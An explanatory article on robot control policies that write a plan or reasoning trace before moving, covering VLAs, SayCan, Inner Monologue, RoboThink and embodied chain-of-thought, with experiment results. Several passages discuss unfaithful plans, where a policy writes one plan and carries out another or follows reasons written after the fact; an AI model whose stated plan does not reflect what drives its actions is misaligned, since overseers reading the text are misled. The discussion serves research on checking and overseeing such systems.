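# Robots that write a plan before they act: reliability gains and ways to check the plan

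## How a robot turns an instruction into movement, and where a written plan fits

Some of the neural networks that control robots write a short text before they produce motor commands. The text may list what is on the table, which steps are finished and what the arm will do next. Developers add it because it may make the robot succeed more often, especially on long tasks, and because a person or a second program can read it before the arm moves. Both benefits depend on how the text connects to the movement. To show that connection, this section follows one instruction through a robot, first without a plan and then with one. The instruction, taken from *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), is to put both the alphabet soup and the butter in the basket.

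### From camera image to motor command

A robot's motor commands come from a program called a policy, which the blog Construction Physics defines as something that maps inputs (the robot's state, sensor data, instructions) to robot actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a vision-language model (VLM), a network that reads images and text and answers in text. A VLM can't move a robot on its own, so developers turn it into a VLA by training it further on recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person steering, until it outputs the movement that came next in the recording.

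*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes the loop in RT-2, the Google model from July 2023 that gave VLAs their name. RT-2 receives a camera image and a prompt, then outputs numbers such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". These give the robot a position for the gripper, three angles and how far to open it. The arm moves a few inches, the camera takes a new picture, and the model receives it with the same prompt. Moving one can of cola may take dozens of rounds. The training data came from 13 robots, which people steered through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months.

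Later models usually produce an action chunk, a short run of motor commands that the robot carries out before the model takes in new images. *π0.5* (2025) describes one of the best-known models, built by the company Physical Intelligence. This model outputs target positions for the arms and gripper 50 times a second, so a chunk of 50 commands would last one second. Simple feedback controllers move the joints towards each target, with no separate trajectory planning or collision detection.

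In the soup and butter task, a policy without a plan takes in the camera images, the joint positions and the instruction, outputs a chunk that moves the gripper closer to the soup, and repeats this until both items are in the basket. Because the output doesn't name the item the policy is reaching for, an onlooker who sees the arm drift towards a packet of cream cheese cannot tell whether the policy misidentified the packet as the butter, lost track of the order, or aimed badly.

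### The same task with a plan

A policy that plans first writes text after it receives the images and before it produces the chunk. In the format that Wu and colleagues use, the text lists all the steps of the task, the steps already done, and the step to do now. Here the steps, or sub-tasks, would be: pick up the soup, place it in the basket, pick up the butter, place it in the basket. The network produces movements for "pick up the soup". When it has finished them, it switches back to text and updates the list before starting the next sub-task. Some models write more. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) shows a robot doing toy-sized chores. Its text also includes the positions of objects in the image and a reason for the next move: the arm should move to the corn because it has not grasped it yet. A longer plan that describes the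 scene and gives reasons for the next move is called a reasoning trace.

The plan-then-act pattern is sometimes called chain of action, after chain of thought, in which a language model writes intermediate steps before its answer. *Chain-of-Action* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase differently, for a policy that writes no text. The policy first predicts a keyframe, such as the moment when the gripper closes on the soup, and then generates the movements leading up to it in reverse order, back to the arm's current position.

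### Why a policy can ignore its own plan

Write o for the observation (with the instruction included), z for the plan and a for the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say*, describe a policy π that plans first as

π(a, z | o) = π(a | z, o) π(z | o)

The right-hand factor is the probability of writing plan z given the observation o, and the other is the probability of action a given both the plan and the observation. This is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any model that writes text and then acts, even if the text barely affects the action. Both factors include o, so the part of the network that produces the action still receives the images directly. If π(a | z, o) is the same for every z, the plan has no effect on how the arm moves.

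Foutter and colleagues therefore distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects what actually determines the robot's actions. Formally, faithfulness is defined by what happens to the action when someone changes the plan's text. A plan can be useful without being faithful, for instance if training on plans improved the network's vision but the finished policy acts on the images alone.

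There is a good reason to expect training to produce policies that neglect text. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) and *LangForce* (2026) both start from the same inequality, in which v is the image and ℓ the instruction:

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much the instruction helps predict the action once the image is known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction remains given the image. If every training scene with a soup tin and a basket came with the instruction to put the soup in the basket, the image would determine the instruction. The right side would then be near zero, and so would the left, so a policy that looked only at the image would fit the training data almost as well as one that read the text. *LangForce* concludes that such data in theory prevent the model from learning to depend on the instruction. The inequality does not support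 a conclusion that strong, because a policy that reads the text also fits the data. It does show that training barely penalises a policy for ignoring the instruction. The same inequality holds with a plan in place of the instruction, and a plan is often easy to predict from the observation because the model has just written it from that observation.

Experiments support this for instructions. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a policy called OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions in simulated tabletop tasks. Its success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks that differ in which object to pick up. When the instructions instead named a different object, such as the tomato sauce rather than the original alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the policies tested tended to keep reaching for the original object.

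Designers can block some of the ways a robot might bypass its written plan. In *π0.5*, the part that produces actions receives the sub-task text and the images but not the instruction, so the plan is the only text indicating that the butter comes next. That part can still infer the next step from the images, especially when the scene suggests one obvious task.

### Three places for a plan

The oldest arrangement puts a separate planner above the policy. Google's PaLM-E, which Lee describes as the forerunner of RT-2, was a VLM that ran in the cloud and wrote commands such as "move the blue block to the left". A smaller model on the robot turned each command into movement. Other planners pick from a list of skills, which are movement routines the robot already has and can call by name. The planner sends its text as a message to a separate program, so a person can read, block or replace it before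 it arrives.

In the second arrangement, the policy writes the text itself, as in the models of Wu and colleagues and in *π0.5*. One network produces both the text and the actions, drawing on the same knowledge of images and language. *π0.5* updates its sub-task less often than its actions, whereas embodied chain-of-thought models write a full trace before each action, which makes them slower.

The text can also be used only in training, and Chen and colleagues tried several ways of doing this. One trains the network first to write traces and then to act. Another, reasoning dropout, puts the trace before the action in some training examples and leaves it out of others, so that the policy can skip the text when the robot is working. On a simulated set of 90 tasks, reasoning dropout and full written reasoning both reached about 90%. On real robot arms, full reasoning did better. Giving the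 network meaningless filler text of similar length did not beat the ordinary policy in any version, so extra computation alone does not seem to explain the gains.

A plan written from the observation adds no new information about the scene. It can help because learning to write plans taught the network to represent useful things, or because the action is easier to work out once the sub-task is written down. Only the second benefit requires the robot to write the plan at run time, but if it skips this step, people have no written plan to check.

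### What a plan could add, in numbers

The case for plans is strongest on long tasks, because small failure rates compound. If a robot gets each step of a ten-step task right 95% of the time, it completes all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If it can retry a failed step once, each step succeeds with probability p + (1 − p) × d × r, where p is the chance that the first attempt works, d is the share of failures that are detected, and r is the chance that the second attempt works.

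| Ten steps, first attempt works 95% of the time | Each step | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 95% | 60% |
| One retry, every failure noticed | 99.75% | 98% |
| One retry, 80% of failures noticed | 98.8% | 89% |
| One retry, every failure noticed, but the retry works only half the time | 97.5% | 78% |

These figures are illustrative, not measured from any robot. A written plan affects d, because a camera image can show whether a step such as "pick up the soup" succeeded, which makes a failure easier to detect. The gain isn't due to the plan alone, however, since a policy without a plan may also try again when the next image shows the soup still on the table.

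The sum assumes that steps are independent and failures are recoverable, and neither assumption holds very well in a kitchen. A policy that has mistaken the cream cheese for the butter will probably do so again on the second attempt, as in the last row. If the soup lands in the middle of the basket, there may be no room for the butter, so one step's outcome changes the odds of another. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) therefore treats long tasks as a problem of estimating and maximising the probability that a whole sequence of behaviours succeeds. Errors also build up within a step. A slightly wrong movement puts the arm in a position that no demonstration covered, so the next prediction gets worse and the arm drifts further. Action chunks reduce this drift, but a list of sub-tasks has no direct effect on it.

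Some failures are permanent, such as dropping and breaking a jar. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists irreversibility and outcomes that the robot cannot verify among five constraints that distinguish physical work from work on a computer. Only 3 of the 64 benchmarks it surveys explicitly assess whether a system can judge the outcome of its own action. Researchers seldom measure the value of d, although much of the table depends on it.

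### Success rates and LIBERO

They measure the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completed the task. Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated robot-arm tasks, each with 50 demonstrations. *LIBERO* (2023) divides the tasks into suites. LIBERO-Spatial varies where objects are placed, LIBERO-Object varies the object, and LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and layout the same and varies only what the robot should do. Another 100 mixed tasks are split into 90 short ones (LIBERO-90) and 10 long ones (LIBERO-Long). *TGRPO* (2025) lists putting the soup in the basket and putting the butter in the basket as separate LIBERO-Object tasks, so the running example joins two short tasks into a longer one.

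The usual test, LIBERO, covers 40 tasks with 50 attempts each, and policies now score close to the maximum. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found six models between 96.52% and 98.10%, with LIBERO-Long the hardest suite for five of them. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) shows that a high score may not require a trained policy. Its program finds the moments in the demonstrations that most resemble the current situation and blends the movements that followed them, and it succeeds 91.7% of the time. Without the instruction, its success rate falls by 27.1 percentage points, so a robot can't pass LIBERO as a whole by sight alone.

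Out-of-distribution tests, which use objects, scenes or wordings unlike those in the training data, are more informative. LIBERO-Plus alters LIBERO tasks in seven ways, including the camera angle, the lighting, the layout and the arm's starting pose. Fei and colleagues saw one policy, π0, drop from 94.2% to 6.6% when only the starting pose changed. Newer policies are less affected. On a fixed sample of 420 altered tasks, Grachev and colleagues measured 85.5% for π0.5 and 82.4% for their look-up program. π0.5 scored 97.7% on the ordinary tasks.

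The margin of error also depends on the number of attempts. Grachev and colleagues put it at about 1.2 percentage points either way for 2,000 attempts. With 50 attempts, which is a lot for a real robot, the margin around a 90% success rate is about 8 points. A gain of a point or two on ordinary LIBERO is therefore weak evidence that a planning model is better, and the gains worth looking for are on long tasks and tasks with disturbances.

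### What to ask of a written plan

A success rate also leaves open why a robot succeeded or failed. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, asks whether a robot understood what the user meant, whether its actions had the intended effects, and whether its internal picture of the world still matches reality. When the robot writes a plan, an engineer can put more specific questions to it:

- Is the plan true of the scene? A plan to pick up the butter is no use if the only packet on the table is cream cheese. A statement in a plan is grounded if the robot's observations support it.
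- Is it permitted? The plan may describe the table perfectly and still carry an open tin of soup over somebody's laptop.
- Does it determine the actions? This is the question of faithfulness. Agreement between text and movement does not settle it, because, as Foutter and colleagues point out, the network may compute the action along a path that bypasses the text. A more direct test is to change "soup" to "butter" in the plan and watch where the arm goes.
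- Will the actions achieve it? Wu and colleagues show a correct plan to pick up the soup followed by a grasp of the cream cheese. They call this a lack of faithfulness too, but a policy can follow its text closely and still let the tin slip.
- Should a person decide? If there are two tins of soup on the table and the instruction fits both, the robot may do better to ask.

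## SayCan, a language model that chooses among a robot's skills

Robot planning is much older than language models. Shakey, a wheeled robot built at the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s, was the first with a planning component, as Liu, Jiang and colleagues note in *LLM+P* (2023). Its planner, STRIPS, used a list of facts about the world and a list of actions, each with preconditions (facts that must hold beforehand) and effects (facts that the action changes). Picking up a soup tin, for instance, requires an empty gripper and leaves it full. STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal, with each action's preconditions met when its turn came. In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued that robots do better without such plans. Keeping a stored description of the world accurate is slow, he argued, and fails as soon as somebody moves the tin,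 while a robot that reacts directly to its sensors can just look at the tin. His own robots had no central planner and ran on layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering about.

### How SayCan chooses a step

SayCan, a Google system from 2022, combines a written plan with skills that react to the camera, without requiring anyone to write out preconditions and effects. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) start from the problem that a language model may suggest actions a robot can't perform. If someone asks for help with a spilled drink, for example, the model may suggest a vacuum cleaner even if the robot can't operate one.

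SayCan therefore limits the language model to a fixed list of skills. Each skill has a short label such as "pick up the sponge", a policy that carries it out, and a value function, which is a network that estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from the current situation. SayCan then builds the plan one step at a time:

1. The language model scores each label as the next step. A language model can compute how probable a given piece of text is as a continuation, so SayCan supplies the instruction and the beginning of an answer ("I would: 1.") and reads off the probability of every label.
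2. The value functions score each skill's chance of success, given what the camera shows.
3. SayCan multiplies the two scores, runs the skill with the highest product and adds its label to the answer. Then it scores all the skills again, until the label "done" wins.

For an instruction i, a current state s and a skill with label ℓ, the product is

p(ℓ | i) × p(c | s, ℓ)

where c means that the robot completes the skill. Multiplying makes sense if a failed skill contributes nothing to the task and a completed one contributes with the probability that the language model gives its label. The second factor is a probability because of the way Ahn and colleagues trained the value functions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, with a reward of 1 for an attempt that ended in success and 0 for any other. The average reward to expect from a given state is then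 the chance of success.

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the robot is standing in an empty part of the kitchen. With three skills and invented numbers, the first choice might look like this:

| Skill | Useful next step? (language model) | Likely to work from here? (value function) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
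| Find an apple | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The product of the two scores selects "find a sponge". With only the language model's scores, the robot would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there, and the value functions don't indicate whether the task calls for a sponge or an apple. Once the robot has reached a sponge, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.85, and the language model's score for "pick up the sponge" might rise to 0.70 because the text now lists the sponge as found. That skill then has the highest product, about 0.60.

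A value function serves roughly the same purpose as a STRIPS precondition, but it is learned from experience and gives a graded value instead of true or false. Unlike a STRIPS planner, SayCan doesn't search ahead. It picks the best next step each time without checking that the sequence will reach the goal, so it can't rule out a step that works now but blocks a later one.

### Good plans and failed movements

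Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions, from "let go of the coke can" to requests that took more than ten steps. They tested it in a mock kitchen, where its skills had been trained, and in a real office kitchen. The language model was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. Three raters judged whether the skills chosen in each plan could achieve the instruction, even if the robot failed to carry them out. Separately, three raters watched the robot and judged whether it had done the task. Both measures of success required at least two of the three votes.

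| Instructions | Number | Mock kitchen: planned | Mock kitchen: executed | Real kitchen: planned | Real kitchen: executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 15 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Vague nouns ("bring me a fruit") | 15 | 67% | 47% | 60% | 40% |
| Vague verbs ("restock the chips") | 15 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 73% |
| Spelled-out commands | 15 | 93% | 87% | 93% | 47% |
| Task already part-done | 11 | 64% | 55% | 64% | 55% |
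| Crowd-sourced wording | 15 | 87% | 87% | 73% | 60% |
| Long tasks | 15 | 73% | 47% | 73% | 47% |
| All | 101 | 84% | 74% | 81% | 60% |

In the real kitchen, the planning success rate was 3 points lower than in the mock kitchen, and the execution success rate was 14 points lower. The difference in execution was clearest for the spelled-out commands, although there were only 15 of them. The robot planned 14 correctly in both kitchens, but completed 13 in the mock kitchen and 7 in the real one. Across all instructions, if every completed task had a correct plan, about 88% of the correct plans worked in the mock kitchen and 74% in the real one. The gap between planning and execution was wider when Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers. On 21 requests, every plan was correct but only a third of them worked, so checking the plans beforehand would not have prevented the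 failures.

Better plans led to more completed tasks. With FLAN, a weaker language model than PaLM, planning success in the mock kitchen was 14 points lower, at 70%, and execution success was 13 points lower, at 61%. Removing the value functions cut planning success from 84% to 67%, and from 64% to 18% on tasks that were already partly done, where the right next step depends on the state of the room. When Ahn and colleagues removed the language model and gave the whole instruction to the skill policy, it completed none of the 101 tasks. The policy had learned only short commands, so this result doesn't show how a VLA trained on longer instructions would have done.

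On long tasks the language model often chose "done" too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. It also had trouble with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". Ahn and colleagues found that the model handled negation better when it wrote a sentence of explanation, an early form of the reasoning trace, before scoring the skills. They show a few successful examples but no success rate.

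### Inner Monologue: adding the outcome to the text

After each skill, SayCan adds the skill's label to the language model's text, whether or not the skill worked. If the sponge slips out of the gripper, the text still records it as picked up. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022), also from Google, kept the skills and the language model but added the outcome of each step to the text. A success detector adds whether the last skill worked, and an object recogniser adds what is in view. The language model can also generate questions for a person, and a later system, KnowNo, calculates when a robot should ask them. When a person reported that a purple block was too heavy to lift, the model's next step was to find a lighter one.

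The group compared this with SayCan in the kitchen over 120 attempts, and in some of them people deliberately made a skill fail. SayCan completed 30.8% of the tasks. Success feedback raised that to 48.7%, and adding the list of objects raised it to 60.4%. Much of the gain came from the disturbed attempts. On tasks that combined driving and grasping, SayCan's success rate fell from 50% to zero when people interfered, while the version with both kinds of feedback stayed at 75%.

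The retry calculation in the previous section used d for noticing failures, and these results suggest that noticing them matters a great deal. But a person supplied the list of objects in the kitchen, so the results don't show that a robot could do all the noticing by itself. A test on a tabletop arm used an existing recognition model instead, and added random errors to the arm's movements. Over 20 runs each, a version that looked at the table only once, at the start, succeeded 20% of the time, versions with one kind of feedback 40% or 45%, and a version with both kinds 90%.

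The detectors also made errors. A false alarm made the robot repeat a step that had worked, and a missed failure left the rest of the plan relying on a step that hadn't. Sometimes the text was correct, but the language model still proposed skills for objects that weren't there.

### Can a language model plan at all?

In both Google systems, the language model decides the order of the steps. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has argued with his group since 2022 that language models can't do this reliably. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) distinguish knowing which steps a task usually involves from combining them so that no step blocks or undoes another. They argue that many demonstrations never test the second ability, because the tasks have a single goal or tolerate mistakes.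 Most of SayCan's kitchen tasks don't test it much either, since fetching a sponge seldom interferes with throwing away a can. The drawer tasks are harder, because a robot with one arm must put the chips down on the counter before it can close the drawer, and then pick them up again. SayCan planned those correctly, but its prompt included a drawer example.

Kambhampati's group draws its evidence from puzzles such as restacking blocks, for which software can check every plan. On average, about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 block problems in their ordinary wording, but only 1 of 600 when the actions and objects were given misleading names. Names make no difference to a search program, so the group concluded that GPT-4 was mostly retrieving plans similar to ones it had seen. On graph-colouring problems, GPT-4 did worse when it reviewed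 its own answers than with no review, because it rejected correct ones.

One response is to return the search for a plan to a program descended from STRIPS. In LLM+P, a person first writes a file listing the robot's actions, with their preconditions and effects, in a standard format called PDDL. The language model translates the user's request into a second file containing the objects, the starting state and the goal. A classical planner then finds a sequence of actions, which the language model translates into English. Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on seven kinds of task, with 20 problems each. When any working plan counted as a success, GPT-4 alone solved 30% of the block problems and LLM+P solved 90%. The figures were 0% and 100% for mixing cocktails, and both scored 0% for painting floor tiles. Across all seven kinds of task, GPT-4 alone averaged about 17% and LLM+P about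 69%.

A planner prevents mistakes like one in a plan that GPT-4 wrote on its own, which put block 3 on block 5 and, two steps later, put block 2 there too, although the rules allowed only one block on top of another. But the planner's guarantee covers only the situation described in the file. Most of LLM+P's failures came from translating the problem into that file, as when GPT-4 left out which floor tiles were connected. Without a worked example to copy, GPT-4 produced no usable files in any of the seven domains. Brooks's objection applies here too. If the file places the soup can on the side table but somebody has moved it, a logically correct plan will still send the gripper to the wrong place.

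Kambhampati and colleagues think LLM+P wastes the language model by using it as a translator. They prefer to have it guess whole plans, which a reliable checker tests and, if they fail, sends back with the errors marked. The system returns a plan only if it has passed the check. Within 15 rounds, it solved 82% of the block problems but only about 10% of the renamed ones. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), members of the group combined o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with a checker in the same way, and again the combination did better than the model alone.

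Later results make it hard to defend the claim that language models can't plan by themselves. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) found that an early version of o1 solved 97.8% of the 600 block problems, but only 23.6% of larger ones that took at least 20 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder problems, some with hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360, the best classical planner 234 and GPT-5 205. When every name was replaced by a random string, Gemini still solved 231, while GPT-5 fell to 152. An outside planning language still helps some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports a large gain for GPT-5.4 and almost none for Gemini 3 Flash, which averaged about 97% with or without it.

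It is still true, as the objection says, that a language model can't guarantee a correct plan and uses far more computing power than a classical planner, which often finishes in seconds on one processor core. The puzzles come with a complete and accurate description of the starting state, which a robot has to work out from its cameras. A better planner would not have improved SayCan's results on the drawer tasks, because all of those plans were already correct.

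### RoboThink: what a separate planner can tell a policy

Some systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, still use a separate planner, and the models used as planners have become much stronger. Getting their conclusions to the arm is now a large part of the problem. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) pairs a fast policy with a "reasoning agent", a VLM that monitors the robot. The main policy, Fast-WAM, is built on a video generator. One module represents how the scene is likely to develop, and another produces the movements. The agent, by default Claude Opus 5.5, processes recent images and a table of how far the hand was told to move and how far it went. It does this after each of the first three action chunks and then after every fourth.

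The agent passes its conclusions to the policy through two channels. One is the instruction channel, which specifies what to do. If the robot is fetching the cream cheese and the user wanted the milk, the agent writes a new instruction. That isn't enough on its own, because a policy learns to follow instructions from ordinary starting positions, not from halfway through the wrong task. When the user changed the task after three chunks, the trained policy completed the new one in only 7% of attempts. RoboThink therefore first runs the robot's past commands backwards with the gripper open, which needs no training, and then starts on the new instruction.

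The agent uses the feedback channel to tell the policy how to move. Zhang and colleagues added a fixed error to every motion command, like that of a badly calibrated arm, so that the hand kept ending up a centimetre or two off target. The agent can see the error and write "push right, slightly", but an ordinary policy has never learned what that means. Adding the feedback to Fast-WAM's prompt lowered its success rate under a random drift from 42% to 16%. Without drift, even adding a 38-word note with no content lowered it from 96% to 51%.

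So Zhang and colleagues trained the part of the network that produces movements to read the feedback. They ran the policy under various drifts, corrected its movements by the agent's estimate of the drift, and used the corrected movements as training targets. Half the time they swapped in feedback about a different drift and a matching target. The swaps address the problem from the previous section, that a policy can ignore any text it could have predicted from the image. Because the same image appears with different feedback and different correct movements, only a policy that reads the text can fit the data. With a small training set, the swaps raised success under a constant drift from 47% to 82%. When the researchers reversed the feedback, the untrained policy moved the same way as before and the trained one moved in the opposite direction, which is good evidence that the text determines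 the correction.

| LIBERO tasks with Fast-WAM | Without the agent | With RoboThink |
|---|---|---|
| No drift | 96% | 89% |
| Same drift on every axis | 9% | 87% |
| Random drift | 42% | 84% |
| Request reworded | 51% | 73% |
| Robot told the wrong task | 0% | 96% |
| Robot told the wrong object | 53% | 98% |
| User changes the task after three chunks | 7% | 91% |
| User changes the object after three chunks | 71% | 100% |

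Surprisingly, the robot fetched the right object 53% of the time after being told to fetch another. It was probably reaching for the object it had learned to expect in the scene, as Fei and colleagues found policies doing in LIBERO-Plus. In the first row, where there was no drift, the agent sometimes reported drift anyway, and success fell by 7 points.

The agent can also control the robot directly by writing short programs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded this way in 78% of attempts under the constant drift and 84% under the random one. RoboThink's rates were 87% and 84%, but with 45 attempts behind each figure, the differences are too small to show which is more reliable. A successful attempt took a median of 2.1 minutes with Astra and 55 seconds with RoboThink. The robot spent most of that time standing still, waiting for the agent. Astra also read more than a million tokens (short pieces of text)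 per attempt, compared with about 8,000 for RoboThink.

All of these tests took place in simulators, and results on other tasks were less consistent. On 50 two-armed tasks, success under the constant drift rose from 12% to 74%. With a different policy on a mobile robot in unfamiliar kitchens, it rose from zero to 25%. A constant error is also easy to correct once measured. Subtracting the agent's estimate of the error from the commands, without any feedback text, gave 84% and 93% success on LIBERO. This was about as good as the trained channel, but it requires knowing how the robot's commands are encoded. Running commands backwards returns the arm to its earlier position but does not put back objects it has knocked over.

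RoboThink's messages are as easy to inspect as any separate planner's. The agent also writes an explanation of what went wrong, but the policy never receives it. Software converts the directions and sizes in the agent's answer into stock phrases and sends the policy only those. Anyone checking the robot should therefore read the phrases as well as the explanation.

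## Embodied chain-of-thought, one network that writes a plan and then moves

In embodied chain-of-thought, a single network writes a reasoning trace and then continues the same output with the motor command, so no messages pass between programs. RoboThink's policy, by contrast, could use its planner's messages only after training on examples of them. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) and tested it on the design of OpenVLA, then the strongest open-source VLA. Language models that reason in steps mostly break a problem into parts. Zawalski and colleagues argued that a robot also has to look carefully at the scene, so their traces give positions in the camera image as well as a plan.

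### What the network writes

The fields of a trace come in a fixed order, from general to specific. This one is from a robot that has picked up a mushroom and has to put it in a cup:

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Task | Put the mushroom in the white cup. |
| Plan | (1) Move to the mushroom, (2) pick it up, (3) move to the cup, (4) put the mushroom in the cup. |
| Reason for the sub-task | The mushroom is picked up, and the cup is the next object to interact with. |
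| Sub-task | Move to the cup. |
| Reason for the movement | The cup is positioned below the arm. |
| Movement | Move down. |
| Gripper | 111, 61 |
| Objects | white cup (124, 25, 176, 113); wooden table (13, 21, 241, 248); wooden table (10, 21, 249, 250) |

The numbers are pixel positions, two for the gripper and four for the box around each object. The trace lists the same table twice, which is probably harmless. It also gives the wrong reason for the movement, which is more serious. A person watching the robot pointed out that the cup was in front of the gripper, not below it.

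### How other models labelled the recordings

Robot recordings don't come with traces. Zawalski and colleagues used Bridge V2, a public collection of 60,000 demonstrations in which people steered a WidowX robot arm, and each of its more than 2.5 million time steps needed a label. Other models produced the labels in seven days:

1. A VLM called Prismatic describes the scene.
2. An object detector, Grounding DINO, finds the objects that the instruction and the description mention, and draws a box around each.
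3. A short program compares the arm's position with its position four time steps later and turns the difference into a stock phrase such as "move left" or "close gripper". It has 729 possible phrases, of which only 54 occur in more than 0.1% of cases.
4. Two image models locate the gripper in the picture. Because the recording also contains the gripper's position in space, software can fit a formula that converts one position into the other, which evens out the image models' errors.
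5. Google's Gemini 1.0 receives the instruction, the scene description and the list of movements. It writes the plan, the sub-task for each time step, and the reasons.

Gemini wrote the reasons after the movements had been made, which matters to anyone reading the traces as explanations. It was given a written description of the scene, told that the robot had completed the task, and asked what justified each move. The people who steered the arm never gave their own reasons. The network therefore learns to write reasons that fit a movement, whether or not they were why the operator made it. At run time, though, the network writes the reason before it moves the arm, so the text can still influence the movement.

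### Text and movement as one sequence

Like RT-2, OpenVLA expresses a motor command as a short row of numbers, seven in this case. It divides the range of each number into 256 bins and has a token for each bin, so a command is seven tokens long. Zawalski and colleagues put the trace in front of these seven tokens and trained the network to predict the whole sequence, one token at a time. For an observation o, trace tokens z₁ to z_K and command tokens a₁ to a₇, training increases

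log p(z, a | o) = Σₖ log p(zₖ | o, z₁…zₖ₋₁) + Σⱼ log p(aⱼ | o, z, a₁…aⱼ₋₁)

This is the planning policy formula from the first section, written as a sum of logarithms. A trace and its command together take about 350 tokens. If every token has equal weight, the command makes up 2% of the total weight in training.

During training, z is the labelled trace, but at run time it is the trace the network has just written. An error in that trace can put the network in a situation that did not occur in training, and the command may then be wrong too.

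### The comparison on a real arm

To measure the effect of the text, Zawalski and colleagues trained a standard OpenVLA from the same VLM on the same Bridge recordings, without traces. They ran each policy 314 times on 14 kinds of task, from a familiar and an unfamiliar camera position. They also tested a version that wrote only about sub-tasks, as well as Google's RT-2-X, which has 55 billion parameters to OpenVLA's 7 billion and was trained on more robot data. The rows below for groups of tasks are simple averages over the tasks and both camera positions.

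| Tasks | OpenVLA, no text | Sub-tasks only | Full trace | RT-2-X, no text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 73% | 64% | 79% | 69% |
| Spatial relations ("left container") | 21% | 47% | 54% | 15% |
| Unfamiliar objects | 24% | 43% | 58% | 59% |
| Unfamiliar instructions | 21% | 34% | 75% | 38% |
| All attempts | 37% | 48% | 65% | 48% |

The full trace raised the success rate by 28 points overall, but by only about 5 on familiar tasks. The largest gain, more than 50 points, came on instructions that don't name the object. When the instruction was to put the edible object in the bowl, OpenVLA succeeded in 25% of attempts from the familiar camera position and 13% from the other. With traces, the success rates were 88% and 100%. The trace lets the network identify the object before producing a movement, and after that the task is much like any other pick-up.

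Text about sub-tasks accounted for 11 of the 28 points, and the movements and positions for the rest. The results for single tasks are less reliable because each task had only about 11 attempts per camera position. The robot did worse with traces at putting a mushroom in a tall cup (30%, compared with 80% for OpenVLA from the familiar position). But the standard error of the overall rates is about 4 points, so chance doesn't explain the main result.

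The benefit also seems to depend on correct traces. When Zawalski and colleagues tried a related version on simulated images of a different robot, it wrote more faulty traces than on real images of that robot and did no better than OpenVLA.

### Correcting the robot through its text

A trace can help explain a failure. In one attempt to pick up a screwdriver, the robot reached for a hammer, and the trace showed that it had labelled the hammer as the screwdriver. Zawalski and colleagues warn that a policy could write one plan and carry out another. They found that traces and actions often matched, but they give no figure.

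They also changed the text on three of the hardest tasks: putting a mushroom in a tall cup, picking up unfamiliar objects, and picking up something that isn't yellow. Without help, the policy succeeded in 32% of attempts. In new attempts, a person could interrupt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall" or "release the mushroom now!". ChatGPT rewrote the trace to fit the remark, and the policy used the new trace for five time steps. Success rose to 80%. OpenVLA and RT-2-X gained less from one remark per attempt, which ChatGPT worked into the instruction.

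This is good evidence that the text affects the movement. It also lets people redirect the arm in ordinary language, without equipment for steering it. The comparison with the other two policies is less informative, because neither had learned to handle such remarks in an instruction.

The experiment shows less about oversight. The person could watch the arm, so it remains unclear whether reading the trace alone would have revealed the mistake in time. The remarks also gave the policy information it had got wrong or didn't have. Some came close to steering, because a trace that ends in "move right" nearly specifies the command. A policy could follow that one field and ignore the plan and the reasons. Finding out which parts matter would require changing them separately and also inserting wrong text, as later researchers did with the plans of the model DeepThinkVLA.

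### The time it takes to write

The arm has to wait for the text because the model generates tokens one at a time, 7 per command for OpenVLA and 350 for the policy with traces. In their 2025 study of training strategies, Chen and colleagues found that policies of this design produced 3 to 4 commands a second without text and 0.3 to 0.5 with it on an Nvidia 4090 graphics card. A faster card, the H100, and optimised software raised the rate with traces to 1 to 1.2 commands a second. At that speed, the robot can take most of a second to react when an object slips from its gripper.

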